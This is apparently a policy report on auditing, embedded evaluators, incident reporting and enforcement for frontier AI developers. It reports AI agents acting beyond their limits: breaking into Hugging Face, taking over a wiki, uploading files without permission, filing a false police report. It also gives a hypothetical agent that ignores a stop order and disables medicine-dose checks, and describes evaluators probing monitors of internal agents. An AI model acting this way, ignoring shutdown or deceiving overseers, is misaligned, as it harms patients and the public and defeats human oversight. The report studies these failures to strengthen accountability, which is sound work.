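| EU Code of Practice | Yes, if it signed, with two exceptions | Tests the model |
| Illinois SB 315 | Yes, if it is large, from 2028 | Audits compliance with section 10 and assesses internal controls |
| California SB 813 | No | Assesses risks, as a designated verifier |
| California AB 1405 | No, but auditors must register from 2029 | Audits the controls needed to comply with state law |
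| Connecticut pilot | No | Certifies, as one of up to five approved verifiers |

### Who chooses and pays the auditor

In all of these schemes, developers can generally choose and pay their own auditors. Illinois bars developers and auditors from having a financial interest in each other, and both Illinois and SB 813 forbid fees that depend on the audit's result. A developer can still hire a more agreeable auditor the next year, so an auditor who wants to be rehired has a reason to be lenient.

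The best evidence on how much this matters comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. A court order has required many polluting plants there to have a yearly environmental audit since 1996. Each plant hired and paid a private auditor, who measured its pollution and sent a report to the state regulator. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), by Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan, describes a two-year experiment they ran with the regulator on 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat.

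They left about half of the plants, chosen at random, under the existing system. For the others they made several changes at once:

- The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random.
- A central pool paid the auditor a fixed fee, high enough to cover proper measurements.
- Independent engineers went back to a random sample of plants and repeated the auditor's readings.
- In the second year, part of the auditor's pay depended on how accurate the readings were.

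Engineers also took readings at plants under the old system, so the researchers could compare auditors' reports with actual pollution in both groups. Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulate matter (soot and dust from a chimney), when 59% actually did. A suspiciously large number of the reported readings fell just below the limit.

Auditors working under the new rules were about 80% less likely to falsely report a plant as compliant. The plants responded by cutting their emissions by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, roughly a fifth of the typical spread between plants. The worst polluters, which had the most to fear from the regulator, made the biggest reductions. Some auditors worked under the old and new rules at the same time and became more truthful only at the plants under the new rules, so the old system's problem was mostly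 its incentives rather than a shortage of honest auditors.

The experiment can't show how much each change contributed, because the plants received them together. Random assignment and central payment both removed the auditor's reason to please the plant. Repeated readings made a false report risky, and the fixed fee let auditors afford to do the work. Perhaps the threat of a second reading would have been enough alone. The accuracy bonus started later than the rest, and reports became more accurate after it, but by then the auditors had also had a year to learn that the checks were serious. A government that copied only the random assignment could not count on the same result.

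*Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (Short, Toffel and Hugill, 2016) examined nearly 17,000 audits of working conditions at suppliers' factories. Auditors reported fewer violations when the factory paid for the audit than when its customer did. They also reported fewer when the same individual had audited the factory before. The audits were not randomly assigned, so factories that pay for their own might differ in other ways.

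The easiest of the Gujarat changes to adopt for AI is probably the second reading. A different team could repeat a random tenth of the tests in a developer's register and compare the results. Central payment looks feasible too. Levi and colleagues note that the Illinois emergency management agency can already charge large developers a share of the cost of running the Act, and legislators could extend that fee to pay auditors from a common fund. Random assignment is harder when only a few organisations can do the work and some have advised the company they would be auditing. The regulator could instead pick from a shortlist and change the auditor every few years.

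Some parts of an AI audit depend on judgment, unlike measurements of a chimney's emissions, which should be similar whichever engineer takes them. For example, two competent auditors may disagree in good faith about whether a head of safety has enough authority.

The Californian rules address some of the other conflicts of interest. A registered auditor can't audit systems that it designed or ran itself, and can't assign anyone who had a material role in the audited work as an employee of the developer in the previous 12 months. An earlier version of AB 1405 would have stopped auditors from joining the developer for a year after the audit. The final law only bars individual auditors from seeking or accepting a job there while the audit is under way, so they could join the developer as soon as it ends.

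### Access and levels of assurance

An auditor who sees only what a company hands over can in good faith give it a clean report even if the company withheld evidence of problems. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) so that readers know how far they can rely on an audit.

| Level | What the auditor can conclude | Status, according to Brundage and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
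| AAL-1 | Mainly the properties of a particular system, relying heavily on what the company provides | The best of current practice, and a suitable baseline for all frontier AI |
| AAL-2 | Risks across the company, with more non-public information and less reliance on its statements | A near-term goal for the most advanced developers |
| AAL-3 | More of the company's systems and processes, with fewer assumptions taken for granted | Not yet feasible |
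| AAL-4 | That the company has not deceived the auditor in any way that matters | Not yet feasible |

If a developer reports 50 test runs without a failure, an auditor working at the lowest level might accept the company's register and check that the 50 runs are in it. At the next level, the auditor might compare the register with computing bills and ask the testers privately about abandoned batches. To reach AAL-4, the auditor would have to rule out the possibility that the company had forged both the register and the bills. Nobody can currently do this, so even a good audit depends to some extent on the developer's honesty.

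The levels would be most useful on the first page of a published report, where a reader could see that a finding of "no material deviations" came from an AAL-1 audit. They are still a proposal, and no law refers to them. AB 1405 similarly requires auditors to list whatever they did not assess and any material gaps in their access. Illinois asks for the audit's method and the nature of the information reviewed.

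Illinois requires a developer to give its auditors "all materials reasonably necessary", including the full text of any document it has published with redactions. The developer can make the auditors read that text on its premises and forbid them to copy anything or take notes. A ban on notes is understandable for a file that describes how to defeat the developer's filters, but if it also applied to minutes and test logs, an auditor would have to write a detailed report from memory.

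Homewood and colleagues discuss how a reviewer should make a framework checkable. Breaking it into controls that someone can each confirm or refute is more reliable than reading it as it stands and forming an opinion. For example, "We test models before release" might become "the version number in the test register matches the version on sale", "the test ended before the approval was signed" and "the approver received the tester's own page". This takes longer, but two reviewers are more likely to agree, and vague promises are easier to spot because nobody can write controls for them.

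A press release about a "third-party review" could refer to a minimal review or a much more demanding one. In the minimal version, one of the Big Four accounting firms reads policies and organisation charts, and the company announces that a review took place but does not delay any launch to wait for the outcome. In the most demanding version, accountants work with technical experts and examine internal systems as well as documents. The company publishes a summary, shares details privately with people such as regulators, and postpones certain actions until it complies in the most important areas.

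Illinois's publication requirements go well beyond the minimum. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the emergency management agency and the Attorney General. The developer makes the redactions, on much the same terms as in SB 53. The officials have no clear right to the full report, but the Act exempts unredacted copies from freedom-of-information requests, which implies that they might obtain one. An auditor could reduce the risk of selective deletion by stating in the report whether any proposed redaction would change a reader's view of the conclusions.

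A yearly audit can miss most launches, so Brundage and colleagues want each finding to list the assumptions it depends on and to lapse when any of them no longer holds.

### Evaluators inside the company

Most outside evaluators test a model through an interface like the one customers use. They can find out how the model responds to a question about pathogens, but not whether anyone at the company would notice an internal AI agent copying files it shouldn't. In an embedded assessment, outsiders usually work in the developer's offices, with access to systems, staff and documents similar to that of employees doing the same kind of work.

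Charnock and colleagues describe two of these assessments. In March 2026, one METR employee spent three weeks trying to get past some of the systems that Anthropic uses to monitor its internal agents, and found several previously unknown vulnerabilities. In July and August, staff from METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI investigating the attack on Hugging Face. They couldn't query the model involved or look directly at the relevant infrastructure data. They had so much material that they left a substantial part of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

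The first visit shows that a single competent outsider can find real faults in a few weeks. The second shows how much an investigation depends on the access the developer gives its visitors. Both visits were short and narrow in scope, and the companies had agreed to them.

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that his company was "unilaterally committing" to embedded evaluators. OpenAI's Sam Altman then promised to give independent evaluators access like an employee's. Amodei committed to an ongoing arrangement, but Charnock and colleagues, whose paper appeared later that month, do not describe Altman's promise that way. They treated both pledges as future commitments and urged developers to "begin hosting embedded assessments now", so the promised evaluators do not seem to have been in place by then. A company that has kept its pledge should be able to name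 the evaluator, give a starting date and point to a first report.

The same paper recommends that the evaluators stay permanently, cover at least the monitoring, permissions and alignment of internal models, and publish a detailed report every quarter. If the company refuses a request for information, it should give reasons. The company could remove sensitive details from a report but not unwelcome conclusions. The evaluators would take serious unresolved problems to the board and, if that failed, to a government body.

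These terms are sensible, but no law requires developers to accept them, and a developer may not invite back an evaluator that annoys it. Embedded evaluators may also grow too close to the engineers, just as in-house safety specialists can. Unannounced visits by a second organisation, one of the options in the paper, would help with both problems. Two short visits are too little evidence to tell whether embedded evaluators prevent incidents.

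### When an audit becomes a ritual

Michael Power, a professor of accounting, doubted that more auditing generally means more control. In *The Audit Society* (1997), he described how audits spread through British public life in the 1980s and 1990s, from company accounts to hospitals, universities and environmental management. Auditors often couldn't judge the quality of teaching or medical care directly, so they examined the organisation's systems for managing quality. Organisations responded by producing records that auditors could check. The audits reassured the public, but it was hard to tell whether anything had improved. When an audit failed to prevent a scandal, the usual response was to demand more audits.

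Power thought auditing could go wrong in two opposite ways. An organisation may set up a department to satisfy the auditors and shield everyone else from them, which is a form of decoupling. Or the audit may come to dictate the work, so that staff concentrate on whatever gets recorded. In the second case, testers at an AI company might repeat an old test because it is on the auditor's checklist, and have no time to look for dangers that nobody has listed.

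Power's book argues from examples, mostly British, and does not measure how often audits fail. The Gujarat experiment is good evidence against the more pessimistic readings of it, because audits there went from nearly worthless to useful once the incentives changed. But the Gujarat auditors were measuring dust, while Power's criticism applies best to audits of management systems, which are largely what Illinois has ordered.

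A more recent example is the EU's Digital Services Act, which requires online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to pay for an independent audit every year. Its rules on independence are stricter than those in Illinois. An auditor can't serve the same platform for more than ten years in a row, or sell it related services in the 12 months before or after the audit. The auditor's opinion must be "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative". A platform that gets recommendations has a month to explain what it will do about them.

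The first large batch of reports came out in November 2024, many of them by big accounting firms. Auditors did find that platforms had broken some of their duties, but the reports were more convincing on precise obligations, such as whether a platform gives users a reason when it removes a post, than on broader ones, such as whether it had done enough about risks to elections or children's health. No agreed benchmark existed for the broader duties, and auditors often relied on the platforms' own definitions. Some auditors also withheld a conclusion on duties that the Commission was already investigating, where an independent opinion would have been especially interesting.

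Auditors of AI developers will have the same trouble with terms like "state of the art" and "extensively". In a useful report, the auditor would state whose definition they used and whether a stricter one would have changed the result. Other signs that audits have become a ritual are easy to spot in a series of reports. If three annual audits recommend the same improvement, the company isn't acting on the advice. If they recommend only better documentation, the auditors may not have looked at much else. A change of auditors just after a critical report also deserves an explanation.

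### Security, cost and a shortage of auditors

Developers' most serious objection is that giving outsiders access creates a security risk. Homewood and colleagues cite a study that found 247 security incidents caused by third parties at listed companies between 2000 and 2020. The probability of an incident can't be calculated without knowing how many third parties had access in those years, but the theft of a frontier model's weights would be much worse than most of these incidents. The usual precautions are to vet the auditors, log every file they open, split sensitive material between several people and keep it on the premises. Banks and cloud companies already let private firms review their security this way. Few audit questions require access to the weights themselves, so a developer can withhold them and still allow almost all other access. An audit may also uncover a security weakness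 before an attacker exploits it.

The cost of an audit is a weaker objection for the largest companies. Fees, interviews and lawyers' time could burden a small developer, but the Illinois audit requirement applies only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Managers may worry more that an auditor's findings will damage the company's reputation or help someone who sues it. That worry is legitimate, but it is also a reason to have the audit. Clear rules on corrections and redactions can protect a company from auditors' errors, but they shouldn't let it remove accurate criticism.

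The shortage of qualified people is harder to solve. METR took part in both embedded assessments, which suggests that few organizations can do this work. Accounting firms have thousands of auditors who know how to examine controls, but few who can judge whether a biosecurity test is any good, and specialist evaluators are small organizations. Illinois requires only that an auditor have experience employing or contracting with people who understand frontier safety, so an accounting firm can hire the specialists it needs.

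Brundage and colleagues suggest joint teams, accreditation, legal protection for auditors who follow good practice, and a body to audit the auditors, modelled on the one that has overseen American accounting firms since the Enron scandal. They acknowledge that quick growth in auditing could lower standards. Several contributors to their paper work for organisations that evaluate or insure AI and would gain business from compulsory audits.

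### Insurance instead of auditors

The Institute for Law & AI essay proposes a different solution to the conflict of interest that arises when developers hire their own auditors. The law would instead require developers to carry liability insurance. Because a lenient insurer has to pay after a disaster, while a lenient auditor may lose some reputation, insurers would have good reason to inspect a developer properly and charge more if its safeguards were poor. In a blog post, the Institute for Law & AI adds that an insurer can have better incentives than its customers. A fire-resistant house also protects the neighbours, so its owner gains only part of the benefit, but a company that insures the whole street gains from all of it.

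Insurers need to know roughly how often losses happen and how large they are. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* reports that these data are missing and that insurers have started to write AI exclusions into their policies. It recommends a national database of AI incidents and, eventually, a federal backstop for catastrophic losses too large for the private market, similar to the arrangement for American nuclear power. A backstop would make insurance easier to buy, but it would also give insurers less reason to prevent the worst accidents, since taxpayers would bear part of the cost. Any policy with a ceiling has the same problem, because an insurer that can lose at most $1 billion has no financial reason to distinguish between a $2 billion accident and a $200 billion one.

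Insurance might work better for frequent, moderate harms, such as cyberattacks on customers, than for the catastrophes that these laws are mainly about. An insurer would still need an auditor to look at the test register and talk to the engineers, and that auditor would need the same access and rare skills. But the insurer would choose and pay the auditor, which is much closer to the central pool in Gujarat than anything in the current AI laws.

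## Monitoring, incident reporting and correction after assessment

A developer inspected by an auditor or insurer in March may be selling a different product by June. It may have trained the model further or given it new tools, and customers may have found new uses for it. New tools can change a test result even without further training. Tern 4, the invented model from the declaration of March 2027, solved 28 of 100 laboratory problems, below the limit of 40. If Tern AI lets it search scientific papers and run analysis software, it might solve 45. A safeguard can also weaken while the model stays the same, for example when someone publishes a jailbreak that defeats the model's filters.

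### Duties to monitor and reassess

Signatories of the Code of Practice must monitor a model after they put it on the market. The European Commission suggests collecting users' complaints, paying people who find faults, searching public forums for signs of misuse, and analysing usage logs in ways that protect privacy. A developer that lets people download its model weights cannot see most of those logs, so it depends more on forums and outsiders.

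Signatories must also give enough independent evaluators free access to the released model, its written reasoning and the version with the fewest safeguards, unless the model counts as "similarly safe or safer". They can't take legal action against evaluators who follow the rules, and they normally can't delay publication of the findings by more than 30 business days.

If monitoring undermines the case for accepting a model's risks, a signatory to the Code must reassess them. A serious incident or near miss involving a similar model can also require this, so an accident at Anthropic might oblige OpenAI to reassess its own model. When a signatory deliberately changes a model in a way that calls for reassessment, it must finish the reassessment before putting the changed version on the market. For other causes, such as a new jailbreak, the Code allows "a reasonable amount of time" to update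 the report.

Signatories also assess their safety frameworks at least every 12 months, and sooner if they have reason to think a framework is inadequate or that staff aren't following it. The assessment must list any departures from the framework since the last one, with reasons. SB 53 also requires large developers to review their frameworks every year, but it doesn't require such a list. If three successive assessments list no departures, an inspector should compare them with the company's file of waivers.

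SB 53 requires quarterly summaries of "any assessment" the developer has made of risk from internal use, according to AGORA's copy of the statute. A developer that assessed nothing in a quarter may therefore have nothing to summarise, though it could still be breaking its framework, which has to cover the assessment of internal risks. The developer can choose another reasonable schedule, whereas in New York the regulator must agree to any alternative. Officials should be suspicious if two summaries are almost identical even though the company's engineers moved to a much more capable model in between.

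### One incident and its deadlines

Suppose that Tern AI connects Tern 4 to a tool for managing customers' computers, and a Belgian hospital starts using it.

- **Monday 7 June 2027.** The agent ignores an instruction to stop, enters a supplier's network without permission and disables software that checks medicine doses.
- **Wednesday 9 June.** An engineer at Tern AI reads the logs and realises that Tern 4 entered the network.
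- **Monday 14 June, 10 a.m.** The hospital tells Tern AI that the disabled software let a wrong dose through, which seriously injured a patient.
- **Monday 21 June.** Tern AI's incident committee concludes that a loss of control over the model caused the injury.

| Rule | What starts the clock | Time allowed | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code of Practice, serious cybersecurity breach | The engineer learns on 9 June that the model was involved | 5 days | 14 June |
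| Code of Practice, serious harm to health | The company learns of the injury on 14 June | 15 days | 29 June |
| RAISE Act | The company has facts that support a reasonable belief on 14 June | 72 hours | 17 June, 10 a.m. |
| SB 53 | The company "discovers" the incident, on 14 June or arguably 21 June | 15 days | 29 June or 6 July |
| SB 53 and RAISE Act, imminent danger | The company discovers on 14 June that the agent could soon hurt other patients | 24 hours | 15 June, 10 a.m. |

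The 24-hour rule applies only if the danger continues, for instance because the same agent is running at other hospitals. The company must then tell a suitable authority, such as the police. The Code's two other periods are ten days for a death and two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, such as a power grid. The Code allows delay in exceptional circumstances.

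The first report under the Code covers the harm, the chain of events, the model involved and the company's response, as far as the company knows them. While the incident is unresolved, Tern AI must send an update at least every four weeks, so by 12 July if it first reported on 14 June. A final report, with a root cause analysis, is due within 60 days of the incident's resolution. The Code doesn't limit how long an incident can stay unresolved, so an inspector should look for incidents that stay open for a year while the updates barely change.

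A company subject to all three sets of rules will probably find it easiest to report by the earliest deadline and correct the details later. Both states accept amended reports, and under the Code, reporting a serious incident is not an admission of wrongdoing.

### What counts as an incident, and as discovering one

If the hospital had noticed the fault before anyone took the wrong dose, the state deadlines would probably not apply. California and New York define a "critical safety incident" in the same four ways:

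- someone gains access to the model weights, changes them or steals them, and this results in death or injury;
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm;
- a loss of control over a model causes death or injury;
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

Only the last of these can occur without harming anyone, and it excludes deception during "an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior". The exclusion makes sense because a developer that tests for deception should expect to find some. But it is unclear whether the exclusion applies when a model deceives its developer during a test of something else, such as hacking.

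The Code's reporting deadline for a serious cybersecurity breach would apply even if nobody was hurt. The AI Act's definition of a serious incident, in Article 3(49), lists death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, disruption of critical infrastructure, and violations of fundamental rights, but does not separately list cybersecurity breaches. A company that has not signed the Code could therefore argue that it need not report a break-in that did little damage.

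SB 53 also leaves unclear when a company "discovers" an incident, because it doesn't define the word. Discovery could occur when an automatic alert goes off, when an engineer reads the alert, or when a committee agrees on what happened. Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025) describes California as requiring a report only when an incident has definitely taken place. On that reading, a slow committee postpones the deadline. The New York State Senate's *S. 8828* closes much of this gap by starting the reporting period when a company either determines that an incident has occurred or knows of "facts sufficient to establish a reasonable belief" that one has.

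The US Environmental Protection Agency's Audit Policy has a stricter definition of discovery that a developer could borrow. Under the policy, a company discovers a violation when any officer, director, employee or agent has an objectively reasonable basis for believing that one has, or may have, occurred. If Tern AI wrote this into its framework, the company's own reporting deadline would run from the engineer's suspicion, and the committee could take as long as it needed without delaying the first report.

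These definitions help only if developers look for incidents. A company that deletes its agents' logs after a week may be unable to confirm an incident that a customer mentions a month later. The Code therefore expects signatories to keep track of relevant information before an incident occurs.

### Late and incomplete disclosure in 2026

In 2026, agents from several developers reached outside systems during tests. Reuters reported on 16 November that companies had often disclosed such cases weeks or months later, some only after independent researchers had found them. According to The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents*, Anthropic, Meta and the Chinese developer Moonshot AI also reported similar behaviour months later.

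OpenAI published six reports of misbehaviour on 16 September. In one case, from October 2025, a model put a file on the internet without permission. Financial Express' *Self-generated prompts & deception* dates OpenAI's discovery of what appears to be the same case to 25 May 2026. If so, the company took about seven months to notice the behaviour and almost four more to publish it. A stricter reporting deadline could have shortened only the second delay, because the first was a failure of monitoring.

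In another case, OpenAI knew that its agents had misbehaved and decided not to tell the public. CNA's *OpenAI to regularly disclose AI misbehavior, warns safety challenges remain* describes how the agents took over a dormant German wiki in the spring of 2026. OpenAI later said that it had not disclosed this because it wasn't a security incident and resembled behaviour the company had already reported. The second reason is weak from a regulator's point of view, because a repeat can show that the company's correction didn't work, even if it may add little to researchers' understanding of how models misbehave.

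Reports to the authorities are confidential, so a company that publishes an incident late may still have reported it on time. In November, Commissioner Virkkunen told journalists in Lisbon that companies had filed incident reports with the AI Office. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* quotes her as saying that the Commission still lacked an overall view and had learned of some cases from the press. She added that companies sometimes did not know what their own agents were doing. The AI Office has asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents occurred and which were in Europe.

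Her account doesn't establish that either company missed a deadline, because she did not say when the reports arrived and lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers models in testing. But if the regulator has to ask how many incidents there were, it can't yet rely on the reports it has received to count them.

### What developers changed

OpenAI's new internal controls and the promised embedded evaluators may help prevent incidents or find them sooner. The change most directly relevant to late disclosure is *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, a voluntary scheme that OpenAI published with the six reports. "Misalignment" here means a model acting against its developer's intentions.

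According to Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI reveals six new cases of AI misbehavior, vows transparency*, the scheme covers unauthorised actions, attempts to evade oversight and unapproved coordination between AI systems. It applies from development and testing through to public use, and a case can qualify even if it was isolated and caused no harm. The scheme is therefore much broader than SB 53's definition of an incident, and seems to cover the German wiki.

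*OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) describes OpenAI's new internal process for reporting safety issues. Any employee can flag a case, and senior safety and alignment staff decide whether to investigate further. OpenAI says it will publish reports sooner, even before it has fully corrected the behaviour, rather than collecting several cases first. It wants to develop more objective criteria with other developers, researchers and regulators, and is working on ways to report incidents to the US government.

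These promises are useful, but OpenAI's own staff still choose which cases to pursue. An inspector could ask for the full list of cases that employees flagged, compare it with the published reports, and review the company's reasons for leaving any out.

After disclosing an incident, a developer still needs to fix the problem that caused it. If Tern AI responds to the hospital incident only by blocking Tern 4 from that one supplier's network, the agent could do the same thing to another supplier the next day. A better correction would deal with the cause, perhaps by limiting the agent to systems the customer has listed and making sure an operator can always shut it down. Before closing the case, Tern AI should recreate the incident in a safe environment and check that the new limits hold. It should also look for the same weakness in its other models.

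### What makes companies and employees report

Under its 1995 Audit Policy, the Environmental Protection Agency waives or reduces the punitive part of a fine if a company finds a violation itself, discloses it promptly and corrects it. Since a revision in 2000, companies have had 21 days to disclose. In *Coerced Confessions* (2008), Jodi Short and Michael Toffel studied which facilities used the policy. Facilities were more likely to disclose violations if they had recently faced an inspection or other enforcement measure, which presumably led them to expect more scrutiny, and if they had legal immunity for what they disclosed. The facilities were not randomly assigned to these conditions, so other differences between them may explain part of the result.

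A self-report can also be a sign that a company takes its duties seriously. In *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up* (2011), Toffel and Short found that facilities that disclosed violations and committed to policing themselves later improved their compliance and environmental performance. Regulators also inspected them less. But in *Big Field, Small Potatoes* (2004), Pfaff and Sanchirico compared the violations that companies disclosed with those that regulators found, and concluded that the typical disclosure was relatively minor. The disclosed violations were more likely to concern paperwork and less likely to concern emissions.

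AI developers could do the same, reporting a model that made up a figure but not one that hacked a bank. SB 53 also rewards self-reporting less than the Audit Policy does, because it has no fixed penalty discount for a developer that promptly reports its own breach.

Aviation relies more on reports from individual employees. In December 1974, a TWA airliner descended too early on its approach to Dulles airport near Washington and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. A United Airlines crew had narrowly escaped the same accident six weeks earlier. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's. The Federal Aviation Administration set up the Aviation Safety Reporting System in 1976, partly in response. Pilots, controllers and others send their reports to NASA, which removes their names and circulates the lessons. A pilot who reports an unintentional violation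 within ten days can usually avoid a penalty.

The AI laws do less to pass warnings on to competitors. The Code expects a signatory to respond to near misses with similar models, but the signatory may never hear of them because other companies' reports to the AI Office are confidential. California exempts incident reports from its public records law, and from January 2027 it will summarise them once a year in anonymous, aggregated form. OpenAI's voluntary reports may therefore be more useful to a rival's safety team than anything the law requires. Regulators could promptly circulate short warnings that omit the company's name and any details that would help an attacker.

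### How to read a rise in reports

More reports can mean more accidents, but they can also mean that people are looking harder or feel safer speaking up. Danish air traffic controllers used to file about 15 reports a year. After a 2001 law promised them confidentiality and protection from punishment, they filed more than 900 in the first year, according to the Global Aviation Information Network's *A Roadmap to a Just Culture* (2004).

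In *Learning from Mistakes Is Easier Said Than Done* (1996), Amy Edmondson compared medication errors in eight hospital units. She found higher rates of detected errors in units with better leadership and working relationships, probably because nurses there were more willing to discuss mistakes. The sample is small, but the result is a good reason not to rank AI developers by how many incidents they report.

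To separate better detection from more harm, a regulator needs to know what share of incidents the company catches. One way to estimate this is to plant harmless imitation incidents and see how many the monitors notice. Here are invented figures for a company that reports everything it catches:

| | 2027 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| Reported incidents | 40 | 72 |
| Planted incidents that the monitors caught | 20 of 50 (40%) | 45 of 50 (90%) |
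| Estimated total number of incidents | 100 | 80 |
| Agent runs | 10 million | 20 million |
| Estimated incidents per million runs | 10 | 4 |

Reports rose by 80%, yet the estimated number of incidents fell by a fifth, and the rate per run fell by more than half. The estimate depends on the planted incidents being as hard to notice as real ones. If they are easier to notice, the company is missing more incidents than estimated.

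A regulator can also check how fully a company reports incidents by comparing its reports with the incidents that outsiders discover. Suppose journalists and researchers find ten incidents on their own, and the company had already reported six of them. The company is then probably reporting about 60% of the incidents that outsiders can find, though with only ten cases the true share could be anywhere from 26% to 88%. This estimate is weak evidence of how often the company reports incidents that leave no trace outside it.

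Severity also helps explain a rise in incident reports. If minor reports increase while serious injuries and break-ins stay level, better detection is the more likely cause, because serious incidents were always harder to overlook. An increase in serious cases that victims discover first would be much more worrying. The delay between an incident and its discovery should also shrink as monitoring improves.

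Incident counts can be compared only if the definition of an incident stays the same from year to year and between companies. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025), which draws on nine case studies of safety-critical industries, leaves out security incidents in which outsiders compromise an AI system, though it acknowledges that these can be related to the harms it covers. A regulator that excluded them would get a different total from one that included them. California's attorney general has called the Hugging Face attack "only one of 80 known incidents", whereas OpenAI's September reports covered six cases, which it described as an initial set and not evidence of how often its models misbehave. Without a shared definition and the number of agent runs behind each figure, regulators cannot tell from either one whether OpenAI's models are becoming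 safer.

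## How enforcement affects whether companies follow through

A regulator that can't tell how many incidents a developer has had will also struggle to tell whether the developer keeps its other promises. Safety frameworks began as voluntary promises, and companies in older industries have made similar ones for decades. Researchers have studied which of those companies kept their promises and how much inspectors, fines and pressure from neighbours influenced them.

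### Which factories kept their promises

In *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic* (2010), Jodi Short and Michael Toffel studied which American industrial facilities improved their compliance after committing to police themselves. They used data from 1993 to 2003 on facilities subject to the federal Clean Air Act.

Facilities were more likely to follow through if regulators closely monitored them and their competitors. They were less likely to do so if they had made the commitment under an explicit threat of sanctions, for example after an agency invited them to audit themselves and warned of enforcement if they declined. Facilities with a poor compliance record were also less likely to follow through. Short and Toffel concluded that self-regulation can build on a company's willingness to comply but can't replace ordinary enforcement.

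Regular inspections give managers a reason to keep working on compliance after they promise it. A threat aimed at one company also puts pressure on managers, but it may only extract a promise from those who want the regulator to go away. The data can't fully separate this explanation from a simpler one, that regulators threaten the companies they trust least, and those companies would have broken their promises anyway.

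The major AI developers adopted safety frameworks before they faced any legal threat, which on this evidence is a favourable sign. A company that writes its first framework in 2027 because Illinois or New York requires one looks more like the threatened factories. The finding on surveillance is less encouraging for California, which does not routinely inspect frontier developers.

### The chemical industry's Responsible Care programme

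In December 1984 a gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The American chemical industry's trade association responded a few years later with Responsible Care, a set of principles and codes on matters such as preventing pollution and running plants safely. Every member had to sign up. During the 1990s the association did not require outsiders to verify that members followed the codes, and it did not expel members that ignored them.

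Andrew King and Michael Lenox tested the chemical industry's Responsible Care programme in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), using emissions data from 1987 to 1996. Dirtier companies were more likely to take part, and participants improved no faster than other chemical companies. Some results suggested that they improved more slowly. King and Lenox thought that companies could benefit from the programme's reputation without doing what it required, because nobody would punish them.

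Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger reached a harsher conclusion in *Does Industry Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?* (2013). They followed 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001 and did more to account for existing differences between participants and other companies. Plants whose owners took part raised their toxicity-weighted pollution by about 16% compared with similar plants whose owners did not.

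The best evidence in the programme's favour comes from the same two economists, whose *Testing the Effects of Self-Regulation on Industrial Accidents* (2013) estimated that Responsible Care cut the likelihood of an accident at a participating plant by 69%. The two results are compatible. An explosion wrecks the company's own equipment, injures its workers and makes the news, while most of the damage from routine emissions falls on other people, who may never notice. A programme without sanctions may therefore work where the company already has a strong interest in the result and only needs an organised way to achieve it.

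If this explanation is right, voluntary commitments from AI developers should be more reliable on some subjects than on others. A company has good reason to keep its promises on security, because its model weights are its most valuable asset and a thief could take them. It suffers much less if a stranger uses its model to make a pathogen, and that use might never be discovered.

Lenox and Jennifer Nash compared Responsible Care with three other trade-association programmes in *Industry Self-Regulation and Adverse Selection* (2003). The forestry programme, which did expel members for breaking its rules, attracted cleaner companies than average. Four programmes are too few to prove that the threat of expulsion caused this, but the pattern fits King and Lenox's explanation. The chemical association later made outside certification compulsory, so the pollution and accident results do not describe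 Responsible Care as it now operates.

### Pressure from outside the law

Neighbours and customers can punish a company that has broken no law. In *Social License and Environmental Protection* (2004), Neil Gunningham, Robert Kagan and Dorothy Thornton used their research on 14 pulp mills to explain why some mills did more than their permits required. They described a company's "social licence" as the demands and expectations of neighbours, environmental groups and the wider public. A mill that ignored these demands risked protests, lost customers and trouble getting its next permit. Some managers spent money on reducing smells that the law allowed, because people downwind kept complaining.

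Mills seldom bought very expensive equipment to keep their social licence unless regulators also demanded it. But Gunningham and his colleagues found that law can strengthen the social licence. Activists could press a mill harder when the law required it to publish its discharges or gave them a right to object to its permit.

The public usually can't see when an AI model has been badly tested. That changed to some extent in the summer of 2026, when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. On 3 August, 15 states demanded answers from the company (Iowa Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Brenna Bird Leads Coalition Demanding Transparency from OpenAI*, 2026). In November, four non-profit groups sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and two SpaceX companies in San Francisco. Their *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) lists incidents such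 as an Anthropic model's false report to the Philadelphia police, and asks for a court order instead of money.

Developers also face pressure over harm to their users. Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour* describes lawsuits in which eight states accuse ChatGPT of coaching people to hurt themselves or others, and more than 30 lawsuits over a February 2026 mass shooting in British Columbia. OpenAI says it has strengthened ChatGPT's safeguards.

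This pressure is considerable, but it arises from harm that people have already seen. A developer that responds to it sensibly might spend its next million dollars on protecting teenagers and nothing on a better test for biological risk. Published frameworks and transparency reports could widen the social licence, as discharge figures did for the mills, if outsiders can understand these documents well enough to complain.

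### What the maximum fines amount to

SB 53's maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which a company with annual revenue of $40 billion earns in about 13 minutes.

The AI Act's penalties are much more severe. The Commission can fine the provider of a general-purpose model up to 3% of its worldwide turnover in the previous financial year, or €15 million if that is higher. The €15 million maximum applies only to companies with a turnover below €500 million. The table compares the two maximums for three sizes of company, ignoring exchange rates.

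| Annual revenue | SB 53, one violation | Time to earn it | AI Act, maximum | Time to earn it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | $1 million | 9 hours | $30 million | 11 days |
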